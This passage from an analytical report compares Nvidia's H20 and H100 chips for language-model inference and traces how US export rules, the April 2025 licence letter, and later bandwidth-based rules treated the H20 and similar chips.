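|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,500 | 13 | 0.36 s | 0.94 s |
| Conversation | 1,020 | 129 | 2.75 s | 2.73 s |
| Long answer | 1,020 | 2,000 | 41.8 s | 35.5 s |

The two pairs take the same time on the conversation, since the H20s lose as much time in prefill as they gain in decode. The H20s take more than twice as long on the coding request but finish the long answer 6 seconds sooner. An operator who runs prefill on other machines could use the H20s only for decode, where they are faster.

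### Serving many users at once

Operators rarely give a pair of expensive chips to one user. They serve users in batches, so the chips read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. With 16-bit weights and a batch of 10 users, the chips do 20 operations for every two bytes they read, an intensity of 10 operations per byte. Counting only the weights, the intensity equals the number of users, so the H20 reaches its balance point at a batch of 37 and the H100 at 295.

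At 8 bits, the balance points and the intensity both double, and the batch sizes stay the same.

| Users in the batch | Two H100s: time per step | Two H100s: total tokens per second | Two H20s: time per step | Two H20s: total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 17.5 ms | 57 |
| 16 | 20.9 ms | 766 | 17.5 ms | 914 |
| 37 | 20.9 ms | 1,771 | 17.5 ms | 2,114 |
| 44 | 20.9 ms | 2,106 | 20.8 ms | 2,114 |
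| 64 | 20.9 ms | 3,063 | 30.3 ms | 2,114 |
| 128 | 20.9 ms | 6,126 | 60.5 ms | 2,114 |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 14,117 | 139.5 ms | 2,114 |

The H20s produce 19% more tokens than the H100s until the batch reaches 37 users. At that point their arithmetic units are fully occupied, so total output stops rising and each extra user makes everyone wait longer. The H100s catch up at about 44 users, and their output keeps rising. By 295 users they produce 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20s, which matches the ratio of the two chips' TPP.

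An operator cannot always choose the larger batch. Larger batches raise total output but usually make each user wait longer for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The table shows no such delay for the H100s because it counts only the weights.

### The cache of earlier tokens

The chips read the weights once for the whole batch, but every user has a separate key-value cache. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and for each token it stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each containing 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that comes to about 0.33 MB per token, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 2.7 GB.

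After storing 140 GB of weights, two H100s have 20 GB left, enough for seven such conversations. Two H20s have 52 GB left, enough for 19. Each pair would take about 24 milliseconds per step with its memory full, but the H20s would produce roughly 800 tokens per second in total and the H100s only 300. In this case the H20's larger memory matters more than its higher bandwidth. (The H100 operator could compress the weights or add chips, and probably would.)

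Eight chips of either kind have enough memory for well over 100 long conversations. The H100s can then use large batches, but reading the caches takes a growing share of each step, and the H20 does that faster. If the chips finish the cache work before they start on the weights in each layer, the H20's advantage disappears at about 51 users instead of 44. If the software overlaps the two kinds of work perfectly, the advantage lasts until about 144 users. Real systems should fall between 51 and 144.

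Model developers can also shrink the cache. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post on the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala argues that a compression method from DeepSeek makes the speed of short and medium-length conversations depend less on memory bandwidth and more on arithmetic speed. That would favour chips like the H100. However, another feature of DeepSeek's recent models has the opposite effect.

### Mixture-of-experts models

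In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain many networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Liu, who works at the Chinese insurer Taikang, analyses a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20s. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which is routed to 8 of the 256 experts in most layers.

With one user, the chips read only the experts that the token needs. As the batch grows, different tokens choose different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that at least one token has chosen. If tokens choose experts evenly, the expected share is:

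share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^(number of users)

For 64 users, this comes to 87%, so the chips read nearly the whole model in each step. But each token still uses only about one eighteenth of the model, so the intensity rises much more slowly than in a conventional model. Counting only the weights, Liu calculates that an H20 cluster would reach its arithmetic limit at about 670 users instead of 37. Including the arithmetic for a cache of 8,192 tokens per user lowers the number to about 225.

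The cluster may run out of memory long before then. In one common layout, every chip stores the full cache for all users, and Liu finds that about 70 conversations of 8,192 tokens fit. With 64 users, reading weights takes at least 10.5 milliseconds per step and reading the cache 9.2, while arithmetic takes 3.0. In a different layout, each chip stores the caches of only some users, so about 644 conversations fit, but each chip reads more weights per step.

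Liu's figures are calculated minimum times. Most use the chips' advertised speeds, but the network times use measurements from a real cluster. The figures also include the time chips spend coordinating with each other, which the basic roofline model leaves out. With one user and the first layout, coordination takes 4.0 milliseconds and reading weights takes only 0.6 milliseconds, so faster memory would make little difference to that user.

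### The claim that the H20 is 20% faster

The best-known comparison of the two chips is *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). It reported in November 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference", and its headline named the H20. The figure may be a projection from the specifications, because Nvidia had product samples at the time but had not begun mass production, and because the figure is so close to the 19% difference in bandwidth.

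Somala gives more specific figures of 20% more tokens per second at peak and 25% less time between tokens at low batch sizes, but does not describe a test that produced them. The first figure fits the roofline calculation for small batches. The second is harder to explain, because 19% more bandwidth reduces the time per token by only 16%, and a 25% reduction would require a third more bandwidth. The comparison may have used different numbers of chips, or someone may have converted a speed into a time incorrectly.

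The claim is therefore plausible for decode with small batches, if the model fits on the same number of chips of either kind. It does not hold for prefill. It also does not hold for large batches on a conventional model with short conversations, where the H100 can produce several times as many tokens.

Even in the favourable case, a chip with faster memory may lose much of its advantage when running real software. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured decode for one user on four Nvidia GPUs, with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. The H100's memory is rated at 11 times the L4's bandwidth, but in this test it achieved less than four times as much.

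Liu attributes the gap to the time that software spends launching operations on the chip. This overhead does not shrink when memory gets faster. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, an H100 at 27% of peak bandwidth takes about 17.7 milliseconds to produce a token, including less than 5 milliseconds of unavoidable time reading the weights. With the same overhead, an H20 would take about 16.9 milliseconds, making it only 5% faster. Better software can reduce this overhead by launching many operations together, which would bring the H20's lead closer to 19%.

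### What simulations add

A roofline calculation describes a chip by only its peak compute rate and memory bandwidth. Simulators also account for its caches, the size of its arithmetic units and the time needed to start each operation. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator called LLMCompass and compared its predictions with measurements from Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. The predictions were off by an average of 0.7% for prefill and 7.5% for decode.

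They then simulated several variations on the A100's die, running one layer of GPT-3 for eight users with prompts of 2,048 tokens. A design with a quarter of the arithmetic capacity took 3.25 times as long for prefill but only 0.1% longer for decode, and its die was 42% smaller. The roofline model also predicts almost no slowdown in decode, because counting only the weights, eight users give an arithmetic intensity of about 8, well below the balance point even after the cut. The simulator's usual error for decode is much larger than 0.1%, but a large slowdown would still have been visible.

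Raising the memory bandwidth from 0.8 to 2 terabytes per second made decode 1.88 times as fast but shortened prefill by only 14%. Decode sped up by less than the 2.5-fold increase in bandwidth, partly because some small operations spend most of their time starting up.

High bandwidth matters less when nobody is waiting for an answer. Another of their designs replaced the A100's HBM with 512 GB of ordinary DRAM, at half the bandwidth, and added more matrix hardware. It could fit more than 12 times as many requests in a batch. Total output rose by 42% on average, although each request took about nine times as long. Such a chip would be too slow for a chatbot but could process many forms overnight.

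The later *SPAD* study also ran its simulations in LLMCompass. The 22% slowdown in decode from halving an H100's computing capacity is for eight chips and a batch of 64. The roofline model would predict no slowdown from the weights at that batch size. But the simulation halved the number of cores, and each core contains fast local memory and general-purpose arithmetic units as well as matrix hardware. Losing some of that memory and those general-purpose units probably accounts for some of the slowdown. Cutting the number of cores from 132 to 108 made decode take only about 2% longer.

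In a simulation with a batch of two, cutting memory bandwidth by 40% slowed prefill by 17%. Most of the slowdown came from steps that do little arithmetic, such as rescaling numbers between layers. Matrix multiplication slowed much less.

Zhang and colleagues' proposed decode chip has the H100's bandwidth but only 540 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In their simulations, it achieves 97% of the H100's decode performance and 69% of its prefill performance. They kept that much arithmetic capacity so that the chip could still handle prefill when needed. Its TPP would be 8,640, so it would fall under 3A090.a. The H20 has only about a quarter of this chip's arithmetic capacity, which suggests that the export threshold led Nvidia to cut arithmetic capacity further than efficient decode alone would have required.

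Companies have begun to sell systems that run prefill and decode on separate hardware. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists three such pairings from 2026: Amazon's cloud service with the chip designer Cerebras, Nvidia's Rubin with Groq's third-generation chips, and Intel with the chip designer SambaNova. Nvidia claims that its Groq system can produce 35 times as many decode tokens per megawatt as GPUs with HBM, but the paper did not test this claim.

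In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for chip designs that comply with the export limits and run language models as well as possible. Their optimized designs, which are hypothetical, were 27% faster at decode and 4% faster at prefill than the restricted baseline device. A larger gain at decode is expected when a rule limits arithmetic and leaves memory mostly unrestricted, because designers have much more room to improve decode than prefill.

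Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well a rule's measurements predict a chip's performance on actual work. If a regulator knows only the theoretical arithmetic speed, the possible designs cover a wide range of performance. Adding limits on the chip's architecture made that range up to 42.4 times narrower, though that figure comes from the best combination they tried. They suggest that similar limits could define gaming chips by their design, making them inherently poor at AI, instead of relying on how a company markets them.

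Chips with the same TPP can generate text at different speeds, so it helps to measure memory bandwidth as well. Suppose two chips each perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving both a TPP of 2,368, but one has a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second and the other 4. Running the 70-billion-weight model for a single user, a pair of the slower-memory chips can generate at most 29 tokens per second, while a pair of the faster-memory chips can generate at most 57.

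## The Nvidia H20, from compliant design to licence requirement and back

The October 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from selling two earlier export models, the A800 and the H800, in China. Nvidia replaced them with the H20. For more than a year, Nvidia could sell the H20 to most Chinese buyers without a licence because it fell just outside entry 3A090. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence anyway, because of how fast the chip moves data. The government started granting licences that summer, but Nvidia has sold very few H20s under them.

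### How the H20 fits under the thresholds

Within a month of the 2023 rule, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and that their performance and density sat right at the new limits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that campaigned against H20 sales, gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both speeds produce the same score:

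148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The TF32 format makes the classification of Amazon's Inferentia2 uncertain, but it doesn't affect the H20's. The H20 performs 74 trillion TF32 operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368 even if each operation counts as 32 bits.

The H20's performance density depends on the area of its die. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the H20 as a degraded H200. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper family, whose die is commonly quoted at 814 square millimetres. If the H20 uses that die, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

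| Paragraph | What it requires | The H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | Not met |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density too low |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.91 | TPP too low by 32 |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density too low |

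The H20 comes closest to the TPP floor in b.1. At 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second instead of 148, it would score exactly 2,400 and be covered by the entry. The density limit in b.2 leaves a little more room, since it would apply only if the die shrank to 740 square millimetres or less. A chip with so little computing power might have fitted on a much smaller and cheaper die, but the rule would then have covered it.

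According to TechNode (2024), two versions of Intel's Gaudi 3 chip for China also perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 92% fewer than the original's 1,835 trillion. They have the same 128 GB of memory and 3.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth as the original.

Nvidia likewise reduced only the H20's arithmetic performance. The chip's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the figure for its connection speed comes from the Institute for Progress.

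| | H100 | H20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | 989 | 148 | 85% lower |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 85% lower |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 20% higher |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 19% higher |
| Connection to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | None |

This reverses Nvidia's approach with the A800. After BIS dropped the interconnect condition, Nvidia had no regulatory reason to slow the links, and the H20's are more than twice as fast as the A800's.

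### Demand before and after DeepSeek

Chinese companies had little interest in the H20 at first, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). Nvidia still made at least a million of them in 2024, according to estimates cited by the Institute for Progress. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the US government might restrict the H20 in its October 2024 review, possibly by limiting memory capacity.

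Orders for the H20 rose sharply in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Many Chinese companies wanted to run R1, which spends most of its time in decode, where the H20 does well. Buyers may also have been stocking up. According to heise online, many expected the new Trump administration to restrict the chip.

By early April, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimates that this is about 1.33 million chips, assuming a price of roughly $12,000 each. The order figure comes from one news report, but the size of the estimate is believable. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue.

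### The letter of 9 April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in any of those countries. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company filing quoted by TipRanks (2025). In the same filing, Nvidia (2025) said the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

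This test does not involve TPP. It picks out the features that Nvidia had left untouched.

BIS appears to have used an "is informed" letter. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) explains that such a letter privately warns a company of an unacceptable risk, and the warning creates a licence requirement for that company. BIS does not have to publish a rule first. The firm thinks BIS chose this route to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy.

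The stated risk was that someone might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. This connects the letter to an older control. Although the H20 fell outside 3A090, it still belonged to a much broader entry, 3A991, which includes chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more. A company may not export such a chip to China without permission if it knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer. US rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision performance, or 100 of double-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

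The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s would cross the single-precision threshold and fit easily within the volume limit, based on the chip's TF32 speed of 74 trillion operations per second. If regulators counted ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 44 trillion operations per second, the figure would be about 4,500. The choice hardly matters for an order of 1.33 million chips. To avoid building any supercomputer, the three buyers would have had to split the order into almost 500 clusters using the Institute's figure, or nearly 300 using the larger one.

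Oddly, the letter's test depends on bandwidth, while the legal definition of a supercomputer depends on how much arithmetic a system can do and the volume it occupies, so a chip's memory bandwidth has no bearing on whether a system counts as one. Bandwidth does matter in engineering terms, because chips need fast connections to work well in large groups, and Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* notes that the H20's connections were still fast.

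Because of the letter, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion. The charge did not include lost sales, which Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put at $15 billion, according to The Express Tribune.

AMD received a similar demand for its MI308, a data-centre chip it was selling in China. The company expected a charge of up to about $800 million and planned to apply for licences. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who confirmed new requirements for "the Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents" but did not define "equivalents".

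### How reliable the reported thresholds are

The most specific numbers come from Intel. In April 2025 it told Chinese clients that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of these limits:

- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, meaning its connections to other devices
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

A chip with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 GB/s of input-output bandwidth would need a licence under the combined limit, even though it falls below the separate limit for each.

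Intel gave these figures to its clients, the Financial Times reported them, and Reuters summarised the Financial Times report. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) repeat the same story, so their agreement adds no independent support. Still, Intel had good reason to be accurate, because a wrong number could have led it or its customers into an illegal shipment.

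The figures Intel gave its clients are also much stricter than Nvidia's description of its own letter. Read literally, that description covers chips that match the H20's 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The Chinese version of Gaudi 3 has 3.7 TB/s, so on memory bandwidth alone it would fall outside the wording in Nvidia's filing, but it is far above Intel's figure of 1,400 GB/s. BIS may have sent different companies different terms, or Nvidia may have left the numbers out of its filing.

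Jefferies estimated that memory bandwidth was capped at 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, according to an Express Tribune story about a cheaper Nvidia chip with slower memory. The estimate is close to Intel's combined limit and may be a rough version of it. It seems safe to conclude that the real limits were well below the H20's bandwidth, but their exact values are less certain, and they are not part of 3A090.

### Licences without many sales

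In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed course, which Fortune (2025) described as part of a truce in the trade war with China. The government then granted licences for some Chinese customers. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported that Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The arrangement also applied to AMD.

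Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in late August that the government had published no regulation to put the payment into effect, according to a second article from Fortune (2025). Nvidia also warned investors that the demand could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay. Kress said the company had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences but could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, Capital Brief reported. The government's 15% share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

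Yang's *China reportedly enforces blanket halt on Nvidia H20* describes a Jefferies memo reporting that China had barred domestic companies from placing new orders. A bank's memo is weak evidence of government policy, but Nvidia's accounts are consistent with it. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). At $12,000 each, that is roughly 4,200 chips, or about 0.3% of the number the Institute for Progress had estimated were on order in April.

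By late 2026 the argument had largely moved on to the H200, which Trump had approved for sale and BIS had covered in a separate rule in January. The result was similar. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia (2026) stated that it held licences to ship small quantities of H200s to particular Chinese customers, but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Shipments of all its Hopper data-centre products to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue that quarter, or less than $890 million. In November the company assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

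### The case for stopping the sales

The Institute for Progress published its case in April 2025, just before Nvidia disclosed the letter. It argued mainly that the export rules dated from a time when inference mattered little to developing advanced AI. By 2025, developers were using inference to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also gave better answers when they used more computation on each question. A country with more inference chips could therefore build better models and get better answers from them.

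The Institute compared the $16 billion order with Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, which then had 200,000 GPUs. The order had more than six times as many chips. If all the GPUs in Colossus were H100s, as the Institute assumes, the two would be practically equal in aggregate TPP, the government's main measure, with about 3.17 billion for Colossus and about 3.16 billion for the 1.33 million H20s. The H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth.

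Later events support the claim that inference has become more important, at least commercially. Chinese demand rose sharply once buyers had a reasoning model to run, even though the H20 is slow at conventional training. Nvidia has since invested in specialised inference hardware. It reported a payment related to Groq in its August 2026 filing, and now sells Groq's chips alongside its own for decode. It is harder to check whether inference has also become more important militarily. As late as November 2026, the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) still described the purpose of the new data-centre rule as limiting China's ability to train its best models.

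The Institute also relied on the claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is plausible only for decode with small batches. Its broader argument does not depend on this claim, because over a million chips with fast memory would be valuable even if each were somewhat slower than an H100.

Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it was able to make, so the Institute also argued that production for China left fewer chips for American buyers. The $4.5 billion charge shows a limit to this argument, because Nvidia could not simply sell finished H20s to customers who wanted H100s. It sold some of the stock outside China, but not enough to avoid most of the loss. The argument is stronger for chips that Nvidia has not yet made. In a later analysis of the H200, the Institute for Progress cited reports that Nvidia had moved manufacturing capacity from that chip to its newer Vera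 Rubin line.

### The case that a ban would help Huawei

Nvidia replied that if Chinese companies could not buy the H20, they would turn to Huawei, which would then have more money and more customers writing software for its products. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50% since the export controls began, according to *Nvidia Developing Cheaper AI GPU with Slower Memory for China*. Some outside analysts broadly agreed. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told Daily Sabah that the restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China".

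Huawei tried to take advantage. Within weeks of the letter, it was preparing mass shipments of its Ascend 910C chip and planning the newer Ascend 920 as a possible substitute for the H20, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*.

The Institute for Progress doubted that Huawei could make enough chips to replace the H20. It estimated that the 910C had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei's stock of dies and HBM would yield only around a million chips before it had to fall back on older technology. If the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, it would take about 2.7 million 910Cs to replace the 1.33 million H20s on order. The Council on Foreign Relations later made a similar argument, that a chipmaker needs both high quality and very large volumes.

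Washington allowed the sales, which should have protected Nvidia's market, but Chinese buyers took almost nothing. This was awkward for Nvidia's position, because if Beijing was willing to go without H20s and H200s to support its own chipmakers, American permission was not enough to keep customers away from Huawei.

Nvidia could answer that Washington had already given the Chinese government good reason to stop depending on US supply by cutting it off overnight, and that the offer of licences three months later came with a 15% charge and no assurance that it would last. This is plausible and consistent with the sales figures, but the figures would look much the same if Beijing had been planning to favour domestic chips all along. They also do not show how much of the gap was filled by Huawei, by smuggled chips or by computing power rented abroad, and how much was not filled at all.

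Nvidia still has some Chinese business. Direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. That figure covers all products, and Nvidia cautions that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere, so it could be this high even if Nvidia shipped very few Hopper chips to China.

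Nvidia kept growing despite losing H20 sales. Its data-centre revenue rose from $39.1 billion in the quarter when it received the letter to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That growth weakens any argument that the company needed Chinese revenue to stay ahead, though it is little help in judging whether Huawei benefited.

### The metric and the bargaining

The H20's specification, including its TPP of 2,368, did not change between April and July 2025, when the government sent the letter, blocked sales through the licence requirement, and then relented. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about whether the chip was dangerous or whether TPP measured the right thing.

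The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth, so neither measure could justify refusing the H20 and later approving the H200. Chips had improved, though, and the government might argue that the H200 was further behind the best American hardware by 2026 than the H20 had been in 2025. A revenue share is also hard to explain as a security measure, since it does nothing to keep a chip out of a supercomputer. Politics seems to have influenced even the April decision. On the day of the letter, NPR reported in a headline that the administration had backed off restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

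The events before the bargaining show how the metric worked. Nvidia and Intel both cut their chips to 148 trillion operations per second, just under the limit, but kept memory as fast as they could reasonably offer. When the government decided to control the H20, 3A090 as written did not cover it, so the government had to write to individual companies and use a different measure. By then, about a million H20s were already in China. If the coverage definition had included bandwidth, the H20 would have needed a licence from the start. Officials could still have granted every application, but they would have decided before the chips shipped.

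BIS has not closed the gap in its rules on remote access. The November 2026 data-centre rule applies to chips in 3A090 and 4A090, and the H20 on its own is in neither. If only covered chips count towards the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, a data centre in Malaysia could give a Chinese company access to any number of H20s without triggering the new licence requirement. If all chips count, the data centre would reach the limit at 5,068 H20s. BIS can still impose the requirement on specified items by informing the company concerned, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. It did much the same with Nvidia in April 2025.

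## Rules that measure memory bandwidth, and chips they miss

BIS restricted the H20 through letters to individual companies about bandwidth. Two of its published rules also measure memory. A December 2024 rule controls HBM sold separately from any processor, and a January 2026 rule affects how officials review applications to export finished AI chips to China. Both measure DRAM, which some inference chips don't use.

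### High-bandwidth memory sold on its own

Until the end of 2024, Chinese chip designers such as Huawei could not buy the best American AI chips, but they could buy large amounts of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* names Samsung as Huawei's most important HBM supplier and cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

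BIS restricted this trade in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added paragraph c to entry 3A090. The new paragraph uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Memory with a density above 2 needs a licence for export to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications from companies with headquarters there. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. An HBM3 stack, for example, moves about 819 GB/s and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4. A GDDR7 chip might move 112 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, for a density of 0.7. (These are commonly quoted figures,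 and exact sizes vary by manufacturer.)

As with performance density, dividing by area stops buyers from avoiding the control by using more and smaller stacks.

Paragraph c does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor if the combined device's main function is processing. Officials then classify the whole device by its TPP and performance density, under paragraphs a and b. BIS wrote the exclusion so that attaching the memory to a simple interface die does not remove it from paragraph c.

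From December 2024, Samsung needed a licence to sell Huawei a single loose stack of HBM, while Nvidia could still ship 96 GB of HBM to China inside an H20 without one. BIS argued that the controls on the finished product were enough to deal with any concern about the memory inside it, but they were not enough for the H20. The difference had some logic, since the stacks are hard to remove from a finished package and reuse, so the H20 did little to help Huawei build its own processors. But it gave Chinese operators fast memory for running models, and BIS itself described HBM as "critical to both AI training and inference at scale".

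Suppliers can still sell HBM with a density below 3.3 without applying for a licence, under an exception that in practice covers HBM2, which dates from 2016. The chip's designer has to buy the memory directly, the supplier has to ship it straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip generally has to stay below the TPP and performance density thresholds in 3A090. If the number of stacks shipped to certain packaging sites differs by more than 1% from the number returned in finished chips, the supplier has to resolve or report the discrepancy. The nationwide control begins at a density of 2, not at 3.3 as CSIS states. The rule uses 3.3 only for the exception.

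The control seems to have substantially limited Huawei's chip production, although smuggling and stockpiles make its effect harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calls HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which about 430,000 will use foreign HBM from an old stockpile or from smugglers, and another 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Half of the chips, 750,000, will probably contain no HBM. These are model estimates, and even without the control, Huawei would have had trouble getting enough memory during a worldwide shortage.

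### The January 2026 test for licences to China

The second rule applies to finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip has to meet two technical conditions:

- Its TPP is less than 21,000.
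- Its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 GB/s.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which the processor can exchange data with its DRAM chips. It covers HBM in the same package and memory elsewhere on the board, such as GDDR. If the processor reaches some DRAM through its connections to other devices, the exporter may count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must count it as one or the other.

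BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200's figures appear in the earlier comparison with the H100. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, according to commonly quoted specifications, and has a memory bandwidth of 6 TB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
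| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No, exceeds both |
| Groq's first LPU | 6,000 | 0 | Yes |

The MI325X is about 80 points below the TPP limit of 21,000, which suggests that BIS chose that limit to fit the chip. Its memory bandwidth is 8% below the bandwidth limit.

The January test affects only the review of applications for chips that already need a licence, most of them because of their arithmetic performance. It does not extend 3A090 to any new chips. Suppose Nvidia built an H20 with twice the memory bandwidth, at 8,000 GB/s. The chip would fail the test, but its TPP and performance density would still keep it outside 3A090. Without a letter like the one from April 2025, Nvidia would not need a licence, so the bandwidth limit would not apply.

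Unlike the April 2025 restrictions that Intel described, the January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, although applicants must report it. A designer could place some memory behind a fast external link and keep the chip's DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Officials would see the interconnect bandwidth in the application and could still refuse the licence.

The rule's commercial conditions may matter more to chip designers than the technical ones. For each product, the total TPP an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. For every 100,000 H200s Nvidia has sold in the United States, it could export up to 50,000 to China. If it designed a chip only for China, as it did with the H20, it would have no American sales and could export none.

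An independent laboratory in the United States also has to confirm each shipment's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, although it may test a sample instead of every chip. This is stricter than usual, because chips are normally classified using their makers' own figures. Shipping chips through the United States can also be expensive. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, a day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips intended for customers outside the United States.

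Another condition requires the exporter to certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, argued that this condition should also take account of memory. In a letter quoted in The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*, he wrote that every H200 sent to China would use scarce HBM that American customers could have had. Nvidia answered that it could supply all approved orders without affecting other customers.

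The rule led to some sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had stopped shipping them by 17 November 2026 and gave no reason. The data-centre rule that BIS released on 16 November uses aggregate TPP and has no bandwidth test, so the two 2026 rules measure the same chips differently.

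### Bandwidth in proposed laws

Some members of Congress have wanted to set chip thresholds by statute. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and it reportedly defined advanced chips using bandwidth limits as well as compute thresholds. Moolenaar backed it in 2025, but Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove it from the annual defence bill, The Business Times reports. In his letter, Moolenaar notes that the supply conditions in the January rule resemble those in the GAIN AI Act.

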